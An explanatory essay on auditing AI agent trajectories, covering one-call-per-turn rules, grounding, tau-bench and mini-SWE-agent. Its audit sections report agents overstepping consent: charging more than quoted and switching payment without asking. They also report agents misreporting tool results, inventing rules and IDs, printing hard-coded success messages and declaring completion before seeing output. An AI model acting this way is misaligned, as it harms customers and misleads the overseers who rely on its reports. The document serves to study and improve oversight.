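# One tool call per turn and grounded tool results as aids to auditing AI agents

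## How an agent calls tools and what an auditor reads

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with a set of tools. The model writes a request to run a tool, such as a database search or a shell command. Software around the model, called the harness, runs the tool and appends the result to the text that the model reads next. The loop repeats until the model writes an answer instead of a request.

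An agent's run produces a trajectory, the ordered record of prompts, model outputs, tool calls and tool results. An auditor examines the trajectory to establish what the agent did, what information it acted on, and whether it followed the rules. Some designers of agent tests impose a one-call rule, which allows at most one tool call per turn. A turn is one response by the model plus the results of any calls in it. Some designers also require grounding, so that an auditor can trace the agent's assertions and tool inputs to something in the record. Both requirements make agents slower and less flexible. The case for the one-call rule is based mostly on reasoning about how trajectories are built, since nobody appears to have measured how well auditors do when only the number of calls per turn changes.

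### The loop and its notation

*Function calling*, OpenAI's guide for developers, describes tool calling in five steps. The application sends the model a request along with a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema for its arguments. The model responds with a tool call, which names a tool and fills in the arguments. The application, not the model, runs the corresponding code. It sends the output back in a second request, and the model then either answers or makes more calls. Each call carries an identifier, and the application attaches the same identifier to the result, so anyone reading the record later can match the two.

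Much of this pattern goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which gave a language model a few worked examples made up of written thoughts, actions and observations in sequence. For factual questions, the model had three actions: search for a Wikipedia page, look up a string on it, or finish with an answer. A thought has no effect on the environment and returns no observation; it only adds to the text that the model reads next. This division helps an auditor distinguish the model's thoughts from information that came from outside, which Yao and colleagues listed among the method's benefits.

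Yao and colleagues also tested whether the ReAct format kept the model closer to the facts. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require two or more Wikipedia passages, they labelled 200 trajectories by hand, half from ReAct and half from chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons without tools. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the chain-of-thought failures and none of the ReAct failures. Reasoning errors accounted for 16% of the chain-of-thought failures and 47% of the ReAct failures, which they attributed partly to ReAct's rigid structure. Overall accuracy was slightly lower with ReAct, at 27.4% against 29.4%. Because the experiment compared tools with no tools, rather than one call per turn with several, it supports grounding more than the one-call rule.

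Later work weakened the claims about performance. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributed the gains on sequential decision tasks to the close similarity between the worked examples and the test problems, not to interleaving thought with action. Evaluators can still use the format to get a readable record, but they should not expect it to make the agent more capable.

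The loop has a compact notation. Let $h_t$ be the history at turn $t$: the prompts, the user's request and everything that has happened since. The model chooses an action $a_t$ from $h_t$, the environment returns a result $o_t$, and the history grows:

$$h_{t+1} = (h_t, a_t, o_t)$$

Under the one-call rule $a_t$ contains at most one tool call. In a batch the model issues several calls $a_t^1, \dots, a_t^k$ in one turn, and their results arrive together:

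$$h_{t+1} = (h_t, a_t^1, \dots, a_t^k, o_t^1, \dots, o_t^k)$$

The model writes the calls in a batch one after another, so a later call can depend on the text of earlier ones, but not on their results, which enter the history only at $h_{t+1}$.

Google's *Function calling with the Gemini API* makes the same distinction. Parallel calls suit functions that do not depend on each other, while "compositional" calls form a chain in which one call depends on another's result. In the guide's example of a chain, the agent must set a thermostat to 20°C if London is warmer than 20°C and to 18°C otherwise, so it has to check the weather before choosing the setting.

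Agents now commonly make several tool calls in one turn. According to Anthropic's *Parallel tool use*, Claude models from version 4 on do this by default when a request benefits from several tools. *E-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-step tool use in product settings, reports an average of 1.80 calls per turn for Seed-2.1-Pro, 2.06 for Grok-4.5, and at least four for some other models. An evaluator who wants one call per turn therefore has to impose it, which uses more tokens and time.

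### Two shops

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a kettle from whichever of two shops, A and B, charges less.

Under the one-call rule, the agent asks for A's price on the first turn and gets 40. On the second turn, it asks for B's price and gets 35. On the third turn, it orders from B, basing that decision on $h_3$, which contains the request and both prices.

Suppose the agent instead issues all three calls at once: the price at A, the price at B, and an order from B. The results come back as 40, 35 and a confirmation. The user gets the same kettle at the same price, but the agent chose shop B based on $h_1$, which contains only the request. Its choice was therefore either luck or based on some prior belief about the two shops.

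| What an auditor may ask | One call per turn | Batch of three |
|---|---|---|
| Which calls ran, and with what arguments? | Answerable | Answerable |
| Did the order go to the cheaper shop? | Yes | Yes |
| Had the agent received both prices when it chose? | Yes | No |
| Could the returned prices have affected the choice? | Yes | No |
| Did they affect it? | The record does not settle it | No |
| Had both price checks finished when the order ran? | Yes | Depends on how the harness ran the batch |

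A test that scores only the final state passes both agents, but an auditor with the full trajectory can tell them apart. The batch record is, if anything, more conclusive, because it rules out a price comparison altogether. Under the one-call rule, the agent has both prices in front of it when it buys, provided that it asked for them. This case doesn't need the full rule, because an agent that batched the two price checks and ordered on the next turn would also have had both prices when it chose.

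The one-call rule does not remove the limit in the fifth row of the table. *GRADE* (Zhao, 2026), a method for drawing agent runs as graphs, starts from the observation that a trace does not state explicitly what each step relied on. In Zhao's example, an agent reads a price, holds a reservation and then confirms it. If the price goes stale before the agent confirms, the run fails even though every step ran in order. *GRADE* grades each link between steps by how an analyst knows of it: the trace shows the access, extra logging records the link, or the analyst infers the link from an assumption. The weakest assumption, "full history", is that each step used every step before it.

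Zhao applied the method to runs from tau-bench, a benchmark with simulated customers, and linked every consequential write to all earlier database reads, which gives an upper bound on what the write could have used. Linked the same way, the one-call shop record has two links, one from each price to the order, and the batch has none. The links turned out to carry little information about outcomes. Adding features from them raised the score of a model that predicts failed runs from 0.619 to 0.665, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With features from a fake graph, which had the same number of links per step but to different earlier steps, the model scored 0.654, and Zhao's preregistered test could not distinguish the two. Predicting failure is different from auditing, but the result is a reason not to assume that an agent used information just because it had it.

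### Auditability

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three terms that people often treat as the same. Accountability is the goal, and means that an auditor can determine whether a system complied with policy and, if it did not, who or what was responsible. Auditability makes this possible, and means that the system produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence. Auditing is reconstructing the system's behaviour from that evidence.

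They write a complete verdict as $V = (s, c, \nu, r, \sigma)$, where $s$ is the action under audit, $c$ its context, $\nu$ the finding on whether it complied, $r$ the chain of responsibility, and $\sigma$ the protection of the record against tampering. Each part needs its own kind of evidence, and they define measures for each. For actions, they distinguish coverage, the share of relevant actions that the record includes, from fidelity, the share of needed fields that are preserved for each recorded action. A log with three entries that read "price tool, price tool, order tool" would have full coverage of the kettle purchase but almost no fidelity. Context includes failed attempts. If a policy check blocks an agent's email and the agent sends a reworded one, an auditor who sees only the second email cannot tell whether the agent was working around a block.

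The finding $\nu$ can be "comply", "violate" or undecidable from the record. Nian and colleagues prove that if a policy needs a certain field and no relevant entry in the record preserves it, the policy is undecidable however many events the system logs.

This gives the most exact argument for the one-call rule. To check the policy "the agent must receive both prices before it orders", an auditor needs to know where each turn ends. Many logs only list calls and results in the order the harness ran them. In such a list, the batch and the careful purchase both appear as "40, 35, order confirmed", so the auditor cannot tell whether the agent followed the policy. If the harness enforces one call per turn, each call marks a new turn and the list is enough. Recording a turn number with every call would also make batches checkable, so the rule helps when logs lack detail but does nothing that a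 better log could not.

The one-call rule helps with context and the compliance finding, but not with responsibility or integrity, because a log of single calls is as easy to edit as a log of batches. The framework is also better as a set of definitions than as a tested instrument. Nian and colleagues drew their evidence from software they built themselves, and they acknowledge that they have not carried out a complete audit of a deployed system.

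### Grounding

An agent's statement, or an argument it passes to a tool, is grounded if an auditor can trace it to a recorded tool result or to the user's input. Some interfaces provide this trace. In *Single-step vs Multi-step*, a developer guide from the model company Cohere, a user asks what the weather was where they were yesterday. The agent looks up the location, then the weather, and answers that it was cloudy and 18°C in Toronto, Ontario. The interface also returns the character positions of "Toronto, Ontario", "cloudy" and "18°C" in the answer, each with the identifier of the tool result that supports it.

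The same example also shows the limits of grounding. The word "yesterday" has no citation, and the weather tool accepts a location but no date, so nothing in the record supports the claim that it was cloudy yesterday. In the guide, the model also requests the user's location for 30 April, but the call stored beside the result has 25 April. The mismatch is presumably a slip in the documentation. In a real trajectory it would be an audit finding, and an auditor who checked only that each cited phrase matched its source would miss it.

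The check on whether an argument is grounded must also run against $h_t$, the history at the moment of choice. If the order in the batch had carried a maximum price of 35, a search of the whole trajectory would find 35 in B's reply and pass the argument as grounded, although the agent wrote it before the reply existed. Under the one-call rule, checking against $h_t$ means searching only the entries before the call.

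Neither requirement implies the other. LangChain's *How to disable parallel tool calling*, a page from the makers of a popular agent library, shows a user telling a model to call an addition tool twice. With parallel calls disabled, the model makes one call, adding 2 and 2. This meets the one-call requirement, but the arguments have no source because the user supplied no numbers.

### Four places to impose the rule

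The prompt is the weakest place to set a limit of one call per turn, because the model may not follow the instruction. *W&D* (2026), a study of research agents that make many calls at once, tried two ways of asking for a fixed number of calls per turn. A user message before every model response worked better than a single instruction in the system message at the start. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CCTU*, tested nine models on tasks with explicit limits, including limits on parallel calls, and found violations in more than half of cases. That figure covers twelve kinds of constraint, such as answer length and the total number of calls, so the failure rate for the limit on parallel calls alone could be quite different.

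Developers can also set the one-call rule through the vendor's API. According to OpenAI's guide, setting `parallel_tool_calls` to false makes the model call "exactly zero or one" tool. Anthropic's equivalent, `disable_parallel_tool_use`, belongs inside the `tool_choice` setting, not at the top level of the request. It limits the model to at most one call under the default `tool_choice` and to exactly one under the types that force a call, though several current models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, do not support those types. The switch applies only to the request that includes it, so a harness that omits it once can get several calls on that turn. Anthropic's *Troubleshooting tool use* attributes complaints that it has no effect to developers setting it too late, since it must be on the request whose response contains the tool call.

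Google's guide, which covers models up to Gemini 3.5, lists four function-calling modes, none of which limits the number of calls. Google also warns that when a developer combines custom functions with built-in tools such as Google Search, one response may mix calls with results the server has already produced. The end of such a response no longer marks when the model first receives a result. An evaluator comparing models from all three vendors therefore cannot rely on a shared setting to limit the number of calls.

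The third place to limit calls is the harness, which can count them after the model has written them and before any of them run. *The Default Trap* (2026), a study of how to evaluate agents' plans, uses both a switch and a cap. It sets `parallel_tool_calls` to false, and if several calls arrive anyway, the harness ends the run as an error before executing any of them. Ye and colleagues use a softer cap, in which the harness ignores parallel calls above the limit and a validator reports the violation to the model.

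An auditor needs to know what happens to calls beyond the one-per-turn cap. A sample loop in Google's guide takes the first call from the response, runs it, and writes only that call back into the history. If the model had made three calls, the trajectory would show one, and the model's next turn would start from a history without the other two. The sample is meant to illustrate chained calls, not to enforce a limit, but a developer who copies it gets a cap that leaves no record of the calls it drops. Anthropic's format makes this harder to do by accident because the application must return a result for every call, with an error flag and a short explanation for any it chose not to run. A cap can also miss calls, because it counts only those recognised by the parser, the component that turns raw model output into runnable calls.

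Finally, an evaluator can limit what the model is able to generate. A language model produces text one token at a time, and the sampling software can exclude any token that would break a formal grammar. OpenAI offers this for the input to a custom tool, where the grammar controls the form of the input but not the number of calls. A grammar over the whole response could allow one call and nothing after it. Anyone who serves an open-weight model can get much the same effect by stopping generation at the marker that closes the first call. This is the strictest of the four options, but it prevents an auditor from counting how often a model tried to break the rule, which is possible when the rule is set by a prompt and the full log is kept.

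### Settings that only look like the rule

Sequential execution runs a batch's calls one at a time, but it differs from the one-call rule because the agent has already issued all of them. In Strands Agents, an open agent framework, the *ToolExecutorStrategy* setting can be "concurrent" or "sequential", and both values apply to calls that the model has issued in a single turn. Anthropic likewise leaves the order of execution to the developer and requires all results to go back together in the next message. In the shop example, sequential execution guarantees that both price checks finish before the order goes through, but the agent still chose the shop without seeing either price. Sequential execution can prevent collisions between tools and settle some questions about ordering within a batch, but it gives the agent no more information when it chooses each call.

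"Single-step" modes differ even more from the one-call rule. Cohere's `force_single_step` setting makes the model issue one set of calls and then give its final answer. Cohere warns that "single step" does not mean "single tool", because the set may contain several parallel calls. The setting limits the number of rounds, while the one-call rule limits the calls in each round. An agent in this mode could report which shop is cheaper, or buy a kettle without checking the prices, but it could not check both prices and then buy.

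## τ-bench: one call at a time and no invented information

A customer-service agent has to question customers, look up and sometimes change records in a company's database, and follow the company's rules. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for this work, built at Sierra, a company that makes such agents. Under its written policies, agents must make only one tool call at a time and must not invent information. Auditors have since reviewed some of the benchmark's successful runs.

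### The simulated customer and the reward

The benchmark has two domains, an online shop with 115 tasks and an airline with 50. In each task, a second language model plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent never sees. The agent gets the policy as its system prompt, along with tools that read from or write to the database. The agent can take up to 30 actions, each either a message or a tool call. The simulated customer sees only the messages, so it usually can't tell if the agent misreports a tool result, but an auditor with the trajectory can.

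Code in the tools enforces part of the policy. The shop's exchange tool returns an error if the order has not arrived. The airline's cancellation tool does not check whether a ticket is eligible, and under the policy, the agent must confirm eligibility before calling it.

When the conversation ends, a program computes the reward:

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}} \in \{0, 1\}$$

The first factor is 1 if the final database is identical to the one the annotated correct actions produce. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required strings. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she prefers whichever saves more, but she wants to know both amounts. The agent passes if its only write to the database is the return and its messages contain "54.04" and "41.64", regardless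 of what it looks up.

Yao and colleagues also wanted to measure consistency. For a task with $c$ successes in $n$ runs, they estimate the chance that $k$ runs all succeed, and average it over tasks:

$$\text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right]$$

A task on which the agent succeeds in three of four runs contributes 0.75 at $k=1$, 0.5 at $k=2$ and nothing at $k=4$.

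### The rules as written

Under the shop's policy, the agent "should at most make one tool call at a time", and when it makes a call, it "should not respond to the user at the same time". It must also not "make up any information or knowledge or procedures" that neither the user nor the tools provided. The airline's policy has the same three rules in slightly different words.

The ban on calling a tool and replying to the user in the same turn matters most for consent. Both policies require the agent to list the details of a change and get an explicit yes before it writes to the database. Without the ban, an agent could ask "Shall I cancel this?" and cancel in the same turn. The ban keeps the question, the user's reply and the write separate in the record, so an auditor can check their order. The agent can still skip the question, but an auditor can easily see that it did.

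Taken literally, the ban on invented information is too strict, because an agent often has to explain company rules, which come from neither the user nor a tool. An auditor therefore also has to accept the policy document as a source and check the agent's statements about rules against it.

All of these are instructions in a prompt, and the reward does not depend on whether the agent obeys them. Yao and colleagues say their function-calling agents choose either a message or a single tool call at each turn, but later runs did not always follow this. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) includes a GPT-5 run in which the agent looked up four reservations in one turn. The harness evidently ran the calls, since the agent found the right reservation among them, and the run earned full reward. The number of calls in a record also depends on the parser, which in some τ-bench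 runs with Qwen models did not match the model's output format.

### A cancelled flight, turn by turn

Yao and colleagues illustrate the airline domain with a customer who wants to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles. Under the policy, the airline does not change basic economy tickets, and it does not normally cancel them more than 24 hours after booking. The simulated time is 15:00 on 15 May 2024.

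| What happens | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|
| The customer asks to change a flight | What the customer wanted at the start |
| The agent looks up reservation JK9O19 | Whether it looked before it answered |
| The tool returns "basic economy", booked at 18:00 on 14 May | Which facts the agent had from here on |
| The agent explains that it cannot change the ticket but can cancel it and book a new one, and asks whether to do so | The ticket type against the tool result, the rule against the policy, and the age of the booking, which is 21 hours |
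| The customer replies that the agent should just cancel | Whether this counts as explicit consent |
| The agent cancels JK9O19 | Whether the reservation is the right one and the consent came first |
| The tool returns "cancelled" | Whether the write succeeded |

Most of these checks are mechanical, but checking consent requires judgement. The agent had offered to cancel and rebook, and the customer accepted half of the offer without saying yes to a list of details. The hidden instruction also tells the simulated customer to want a new booking if a change is impossible. If the customer never asks for one, the run could fail because of the simulator, and an auditor would need the hidden instruction to see that.

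If the agent had batched the lookup and the cancellation, the final database would have been the same, as in the kettle example, but the agent would have cancelled before the customer had agreed to anything.

### What a full reward leaves open

Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a full reward may not mean that a run was successful. They give the example of an agent that returns an item without asking the customer to confirm. If the return was the correct action, the database matches the expected state and the agent passes.

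In one τ-bench experiment, GPT-4o's prompt omitted the policy, including the one-call rule and the ban on invented information. Success on the shop tasks fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%. On the airline tasks, where common sense is less help with the rules, it fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. An agent can therefore earn the reward on many shop tasks without seeing the rules that an auditor would check.

Their manual analysis covered only failures. They took one GPT-4o run for each of the 115 shop tasks, of which 40 failed, and traced four of the failures to typos or ambiguities in the customer's instruction. The agent was at fault in the other 36:

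- In about 55%, it passed a wrong argument to a tool or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information.
- In 25%, it made the wrong kind of decision. One agent exchanged a single item first, although the policy allows only one exchange call per order and the customer wanted to exchange two.
- In 19%, it completed only part of what the customer had asked for.

Ungrounded arguments were also common. GPT-4o averaged 0.46 calls with a nonexistent ID per shop task, and GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 2.08. GPT-4o scored highest of the 12 models Yao and colleagues tested, with 61.2% on shop tasks and 35.2% on airline tasks, though these scores are now only of historical interest.

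The analysis left out the 75 runs that passed. Sierra later released a tool that uses a language model to attribute errors to the user, the agent or the environment. According to the *τ-bench* README, this tool too takes failed results as its input.

### The audit of successful runs

In March 2026 Cao and colleagues at the travel-technology company Amadeus published an audit of the successes. They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times on each airline and shop task. They call the benchmark τ-bench and cite the original paper, but they appear to have used the software of its successor, τ²-bench. Their case studies refer to a `reward_basis` field, which the newer repository documents, and to a flight-status tool missing from the original list of airline tools.

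GPT-5 also served as the judge. It read the policy, the task's correct answer and the whole transcript, and it named the turn in which each error occurred. A success survived only if the run passed six checks:

- The agent's actions followed the policy.
- Its statements about the policy were accurate.
- Its claims about what it had done matched its tool calls.
- The data it gave the customer matched the tool results.
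- It respected the customer's stated wishes.
- It answered the customer's direct questions.

The check on data counts only the tool results that the agent had received by the time it wrote each message.

| Domain and model | Success rate | Success rate after the six checks | Share of successes that failed a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop, GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| Shop, Kimi | 61% | 27% | 56% |
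| Shop, Mistral | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Airline, Kimi | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Airline, Mistral | 40% | 9% | 78% |

With the checks applied, Mistral fell from ahead of Kimi to behind it on the shop tasks, while the order on the airline tasks stayed the same. Consistency also fell, and no model passed all six checks in all four runs on more than 24% of tasks.

In several of the violations, the agent acted without the customer's consent. One customer asked Kimi to put a refund on a travel certificate. The tool rejected the certificate, and Kimi used a gift card instead without asking. The answer key happened to specify the gift card, so the run received full reward. Mistral told another customer that an upgrade would cost $69, and after the customer agreed, it charged $209.

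Readable trajectories made these findings possible but did not prevent the violations. In the GPT-5 run with four parallel lookups, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. The agent looked up her profile, and the tool returned "regular". The agent later transferred her to a human colleague with a summary that called her a Gold member. The one-call rule would not have prevented this error, because the agent made the profile lookup as a single call, in a turn before the batch. The auditors also found the error despite the batch.

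The reliability of the figures depends on the judge. Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes that the judge had flagged and confirmed 124 of them. In a random sample of 150 of its findings across other error types, they confirmed 134. Both checks covered only errors that the judge had reported, so they measure false alarms but not missed violations. If a GPT-5 judge tends to overlook the kinds of mistakes that GPT-5 makes as an agent, the audit undercounts GPT-5's violations.

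Some individual findings are also doubtful. In two runs of the same task, the agents told a customer that she could not add insurance after booking. Cao and colleagues count this as correct in GPT-5's run but as an invented rule in Mistral's, although the airline policy in the original paper contains the rule. Mistral's run failed other checks anyway, including one for a flight number that no tool had returned. In a few other runs, the simulated customer confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no turn left to act. These cases are too few to overturn the main result, but they make the exact percentages less reliable.

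### Thinker, an agent with several calls per round

*The Art of Tool Interface Design* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) drops the one-call rule on the shop tasks. Its agent, Thinker, can make several calls in one round. In the paper's example, a customer wants the most expensive version of everything in an order, and the agent searches for four products at once. None of the searches depends on another's result, so an auditor loses little when they are made together.

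Thinker raised GPT-4o's success rate from 68.3% to 82.6% and that of Llama 3.1 405B from 49.6% to 81.9%. Only a small part of this came from the extra calls. Wu and colleagues added their changes one at a time and averaged five runs at each stage:

| Change | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Several calls per round | +3.4 points | +1.0 |
| Tools that contain a language model | +0.1 | +10.3 |
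| Improved read tools | −0.1 | +1.4 |
| Business rules as state machines | +8.6 | +15.6 |
| Context management and prompt changes | +2.3 | +4.0 |

The standard deviations around the first change ranged from 1.4 to 3.9 points, so neither gain from several calls is clearly distinguishable from chance. The experiment provides only weak evidence that the one-call rule lowers success on these tasks, and no evidence that it improves success. Wu and colleagues used the benchmark's own reward, so the experiment does not test whether batches made the runs harder to audit. They corrected some faulty tasks and improved the simulated customer, for the baselines as well, so their scores are not comparable with those from 2024.

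The largest gain came from Thinker's mechanism for obtaining consent. The first call to a tool that changes an order is only a dry run, which checks the arguments and returns a confirmation message for the agent to pass on to the customer. The change goes through only after the agent reports that the customer has agreed. This puts the required sequence into code, which neither the one-call rule nor a line in the policy does. An auditor would still have to compare the agent's report with what the customer wrote, because the model decides whether a reply counts as agreement.

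Wu and colleagues also say that multiple calls per turn make the agent more efficient. That is plausible for this benchmark because the prompt is long and the agent rereads it every turn. In the original experiments, input text made up 95.9% of the GPT-4o agent's cost.

### Corrected tasks and later versions

A reward that compares databases is accurate only if its answer key is correct. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) checked every task and found that errors capped the achievable score at roughly 70% in the airline and 92% in the shop. In one airline task, the key has the agent send a customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight. The policy allows this only after the agent has changed or cancelled the reservation, which the customer did not want, so an agent that followed the policy failed. The researchers also judged 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115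 shop instructions too vague, such as one to pay with "the credit card" when the customer has two.

The corrections changed the airline ranking more than the March 2026 audit did. On the original tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.3%, Qwen3-Thinking 49.3% and GPT-5 45.3%. On the corrected ones, GPT-5 scored 78.9%, Claude 72.1% and Qwen3 58.5%. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page of a university leaderboard for agents, lists known faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks and points to a curated version without them. Princeton HAL's *TAU-bench Airline* records that the leaderboard's maintainers removed one agent's results in December 2025 because the worked examples in its harness included tasks from the test. An auditor who looked only at that agent's calls and their results could easily have missed the overlap.

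Sierra has extended the benchmark twice. In *τ²-Bench*, released in 2025, the simulated customer can also act, for instance by restarting a phone while the agent gives directions. The final state then depends on both parties, so an auditor has to work out which of them caused each change. The 2026 version, τ³-bench, adds a banking domain in which the agent has to search a set of documents, and spoken conversations in which both sides can talk at once. Spoken conversations don't divide neatly into turns, so the ban on calling a tool while answering would be harder to apply to them. According to the front page of Sierra's current repository, *τ-Bench*, this version also includes more than 75 task fixes based on the analysis by Cuadron and colleagues. The fixes remove incorrect expected actions, clarify instructions and add missing fallback behaviour.

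Cuadron and colleagues also compared the number of reads and writes in each run with the number in a correct one. Each extra or missing write cut the odds of success by between 55% and 96%, depending on the model and domain, compared with between 1% and 19% for other steps. Some of this difference follows from the scoring, since an unwanted write changes the database and an unwanted read does not. Writes made up only 14 to 18% of all steps. When Cuadron and colleagues had the agent ask for confirmation before every write, Qwen3-Thinking's score on the corrected airline tasks rose from 58.0% to 68.7%. An evaluator could similarly narrow the one-call rule to require only that each write have its own turn. The agent could then make several lookups in one turn, and an auditor could still check which results and what consent the agent had before each change.

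## mini-SWE-agent: one command per turn for comparing models

In τ-bench, an auditor can tell from a tool's name whether a call changes the database. This doesn't work for a coding agent with a command line, because the same tool can read a file or delete it. mini-SWE-agent is a small harness for coding agents. According to its README, *Mini SWE Agent*, it comes from the Princeton and Stanford team behind SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues from open-source projects on GitHub. The agent writes a patch for each issue, and unit tests check the patch. Version 1 of the harness accepted exactly one block of shell code per response. Version 2 dropped that limit in its default mode.

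### One tool, separate processes and a growing history

The harness's main agent class has fewer than 100 lines of code. In a blog post, SWE-bench (2025) described the three design choices behind it.

First, the model's only tool is bash, a standard command-line shell. The model reads files with `cat`, searches them with `grep` and edits them with `sed`. An auditor doesn't have to learn custom tools, and can rerun any command in a copy of the environment. But every call has the same tool name, so the auditor has to read each command to see whether it changed anything.

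Second, each command runs in a new process. Many earlier agents typed commands into a shell that stayed open, which mini-SWE-agent's *FAQ* describes as unreliable. The harness could not easily tell when a command had finished, a bad command could kill the shell, and interrupting a command could corrupt later output. With separate processes, each command has its own output and return code, which is 0 if the command succeeded. A `cd` on one turn has no effect on the next, so the model has to write something like `cd /testbed && ls` each time, which makes the working directory visible in the record. Changes to files persist, so a command's result can still depend on an edit made 30 turns earlier.

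Third, the history only grows. Each step appends to the list of messages, and the harness sends the whole list to the model on the next turn. The saved trajectory up to turn $t$ is therefore the history $h_t$ that a grounding check needs, apart from anything the vendor's server adds. *You don't need long context* (2026) describes a harness based on mini-SWE-agent that compacts the history instead. The model writes a recap, the conversation resets, and the model continues with only the system prompt, the task and the recap. The model is told to include exact values with their sources, but an auditor would still have to check the recap against the discarded messages before accepting a number from it.

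The model sometimes sees only part of what a command printed. *mini-swe-agent 工具与环境* (Wanzai Manong, 2026), a Chinese-language guide to the version 2 source code, describes a default setting that cuts any output above 10,000 characters to its first and last 5,000. The harness shows the model how many characters are missing. An auditor who wants the missing part may have to rerun the command.

Because the history is self-contained, a different model can take over at any turn. The SWE-bench team tested this on 50 tasks, choosing at random between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 on every turn. Together the two models solved 39 tasks, while GPT-5 alone solved 32 and Sonnet 4 alone solved 33. Other combinations did no better than their strongest member. The sample is small, but the handovers evidently worked, which suggests that the messages and files contained most of what a model needed to take over.

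### Exactly one block per response

Gulati's *Notes on mini-swe-agent* includes the version 1 loop and a complete run. The system prompt instructs the model to write a section of reasoning, then exactly one bash code block containing one command "or commands connected with && or ||". The benchmark's longer prompt, which *Live-SWE-agent* (2025) reproduces with small changes, adds a warning in capitals that a response with no block or several blocks will fail.

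In practice, only that response fails, and the run continues. The harness adds the response to the history and counts its bash blocks. If there isn't exactly one, the harness runs nothing, appends an error message and queries the model again. The auditor can see the rejected response and the error message, and can count how often a model broke the format. The Google sample loop described earlier instead drops surplus calls from the history.

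The model must write another response after each rejection, and the harness limits both cost and steps. A version 1 score therefore depends partly on how reliably a model writes the required text format.

### Several commands in one block

The harness counts blocks, so a model can put several commands in one block, and the prompts even recommend combining them. *SWE-Pruner* (2026), a system that trims what coding agents read, uses an adapted version in which a model that needs several commands can either join them in one block or wait for the first result. Other harnesses have the same loophole. The bash tool in *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (2025), which follows the OpenHands coding harness, accepts one command at a time, but its instructions suggest chaining commands with `&&` or `;`. *Hindsight Hint Distillation* (2026) gives its agents the same advice.

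In the shell, `a && b` runs `b` only if `a` succeeds, `a || b` runs `b` only if `a` fails, and `a ; b` runs `b` either way.

Suppose an agent has to change a billing period from 30 days to 31, and writes this block:

`sed -i 's/days=30/days=31/' billing.py ; pytest -q test_billing.py ; git diff --stat`

The first command edits the file, the second runs the tests and the third summarises the changes. But the file is actually in the `src` folder, so the edit fails. The tests then run on the old code and pass. The summary is empty because nothing has changed.

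The harness merges error messages with ordinary output and records only the last command's return code for the whole block. Here the return code is 0, and the combined output shows a missing-file error before "4 passed". Anyone who reads only the return code and the last line will think the edit worked. The return code would have been 0 even if the tests had failed.

| | Joined with `;` | Joined with `&&` | One command per turn |
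|---|---|---|---|
| Return code | 0 | 2 | 2 for the edit, then one for each later command |
| Output | File error and "4 passed" | File error | File error on its own |
| Did the tests run? | Yes, on the old code | No | Only if the agent ran them after seeing the error |
| Could the agent correct the edit before testing? | No | Yes, because the shell stopped at the error | Yes |

With `&&`, the return code at least shows that a command failed, but the auditor has to work out which one from the output. A batch of three separate tool calls would be easier to audit than either joined version, since each call would have its own output and return code. An evaluator who bans batches but allows chaining may therefore get a less readable record. A pipe can also hide a failure. By default, `pytest -q | tail -n 1` returns the code of `tail`, which is normally 0 whether or not the tests pass.

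Gulati's run contains two real examples. The task was to test the Collatz conjecture, which holds that a simple arithmetic rule eventually takes every positive whole number to 1. The agent first searched for existing code with `grep -RIn "collatz" . || true`. `grep` returns 1 when it finds nothing, but `|| true` changed this to 0, so the return code no longer distinguished a match from no match. The agent could still conclude from the empty output that there was no existing code.

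The agent's next block wrote a Python script and ran it. The two commands were on separate lines with neither of the permitted operators between them. This broke the prompt's rule, but the harness ran both because they were in one block. The output included a sentence stating that all tested numbers had reached 1, which the agent had written into the script as fixed text to print whenever the script finished. The agent's conclusion was still correct, because the script could not have finished unless every number had reached 1. But an auditor who only matched the agent's final statement to the tool result would have been comparing two statements the agent wrote.

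Chaining commands can also let an agent finish before it has seen any output. Wanzai Manong ran the same model several times on the same task in a cut-down copy of the harness. In one run, the agent listed the directory, read the result and then declared the task complete. In another, it chained the same two commands as `ls && echo DONE`, which ended the task before it could use the listing to decide whether it was done.

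### Why every model gets the same configuration

The full SWE-bench leaderboard compares whole systems, some of which search for relevant documents, make several attempts or review their own patches. A high score may therefore be due to the model or to the software around it. The SWE-bench team added a separate "bash only" comparison to return to its original focus on the models themselves. Every model runs in mini-SWE-agent on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset. The team says it makes general fixes and clarifies the prompt but does not tune the setup for higher scores. The leaderboard lists the mini-SWE-agent version used for each result.

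Running every model in mini-SWE-agent removes differences in tools, prompts and retry strategies that readers of the scores would otherwise have to find and account for, but it doesn't give every model its best conditions. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, noted that using the same system prompt for every model makes the comparison fairer but leaves out the quality of harnesses and prompts optimised for a particular model. The evaluation company Vals AI, which uses the same harness, acknowledges in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) that another harness may be better for any given model. Models do score differently in other harnesses.

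Small differences in the setup matter more when scores are close. On 1 September 2026, Vals AI ranked Claude Opus 5 first with 97.0%, followed by DeepSeek V4 Pro with 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol with 96.2%. The gap between first and second is three tasks out of 500. Vals AI has since stopped running the benchmark on new models because scores are so high.

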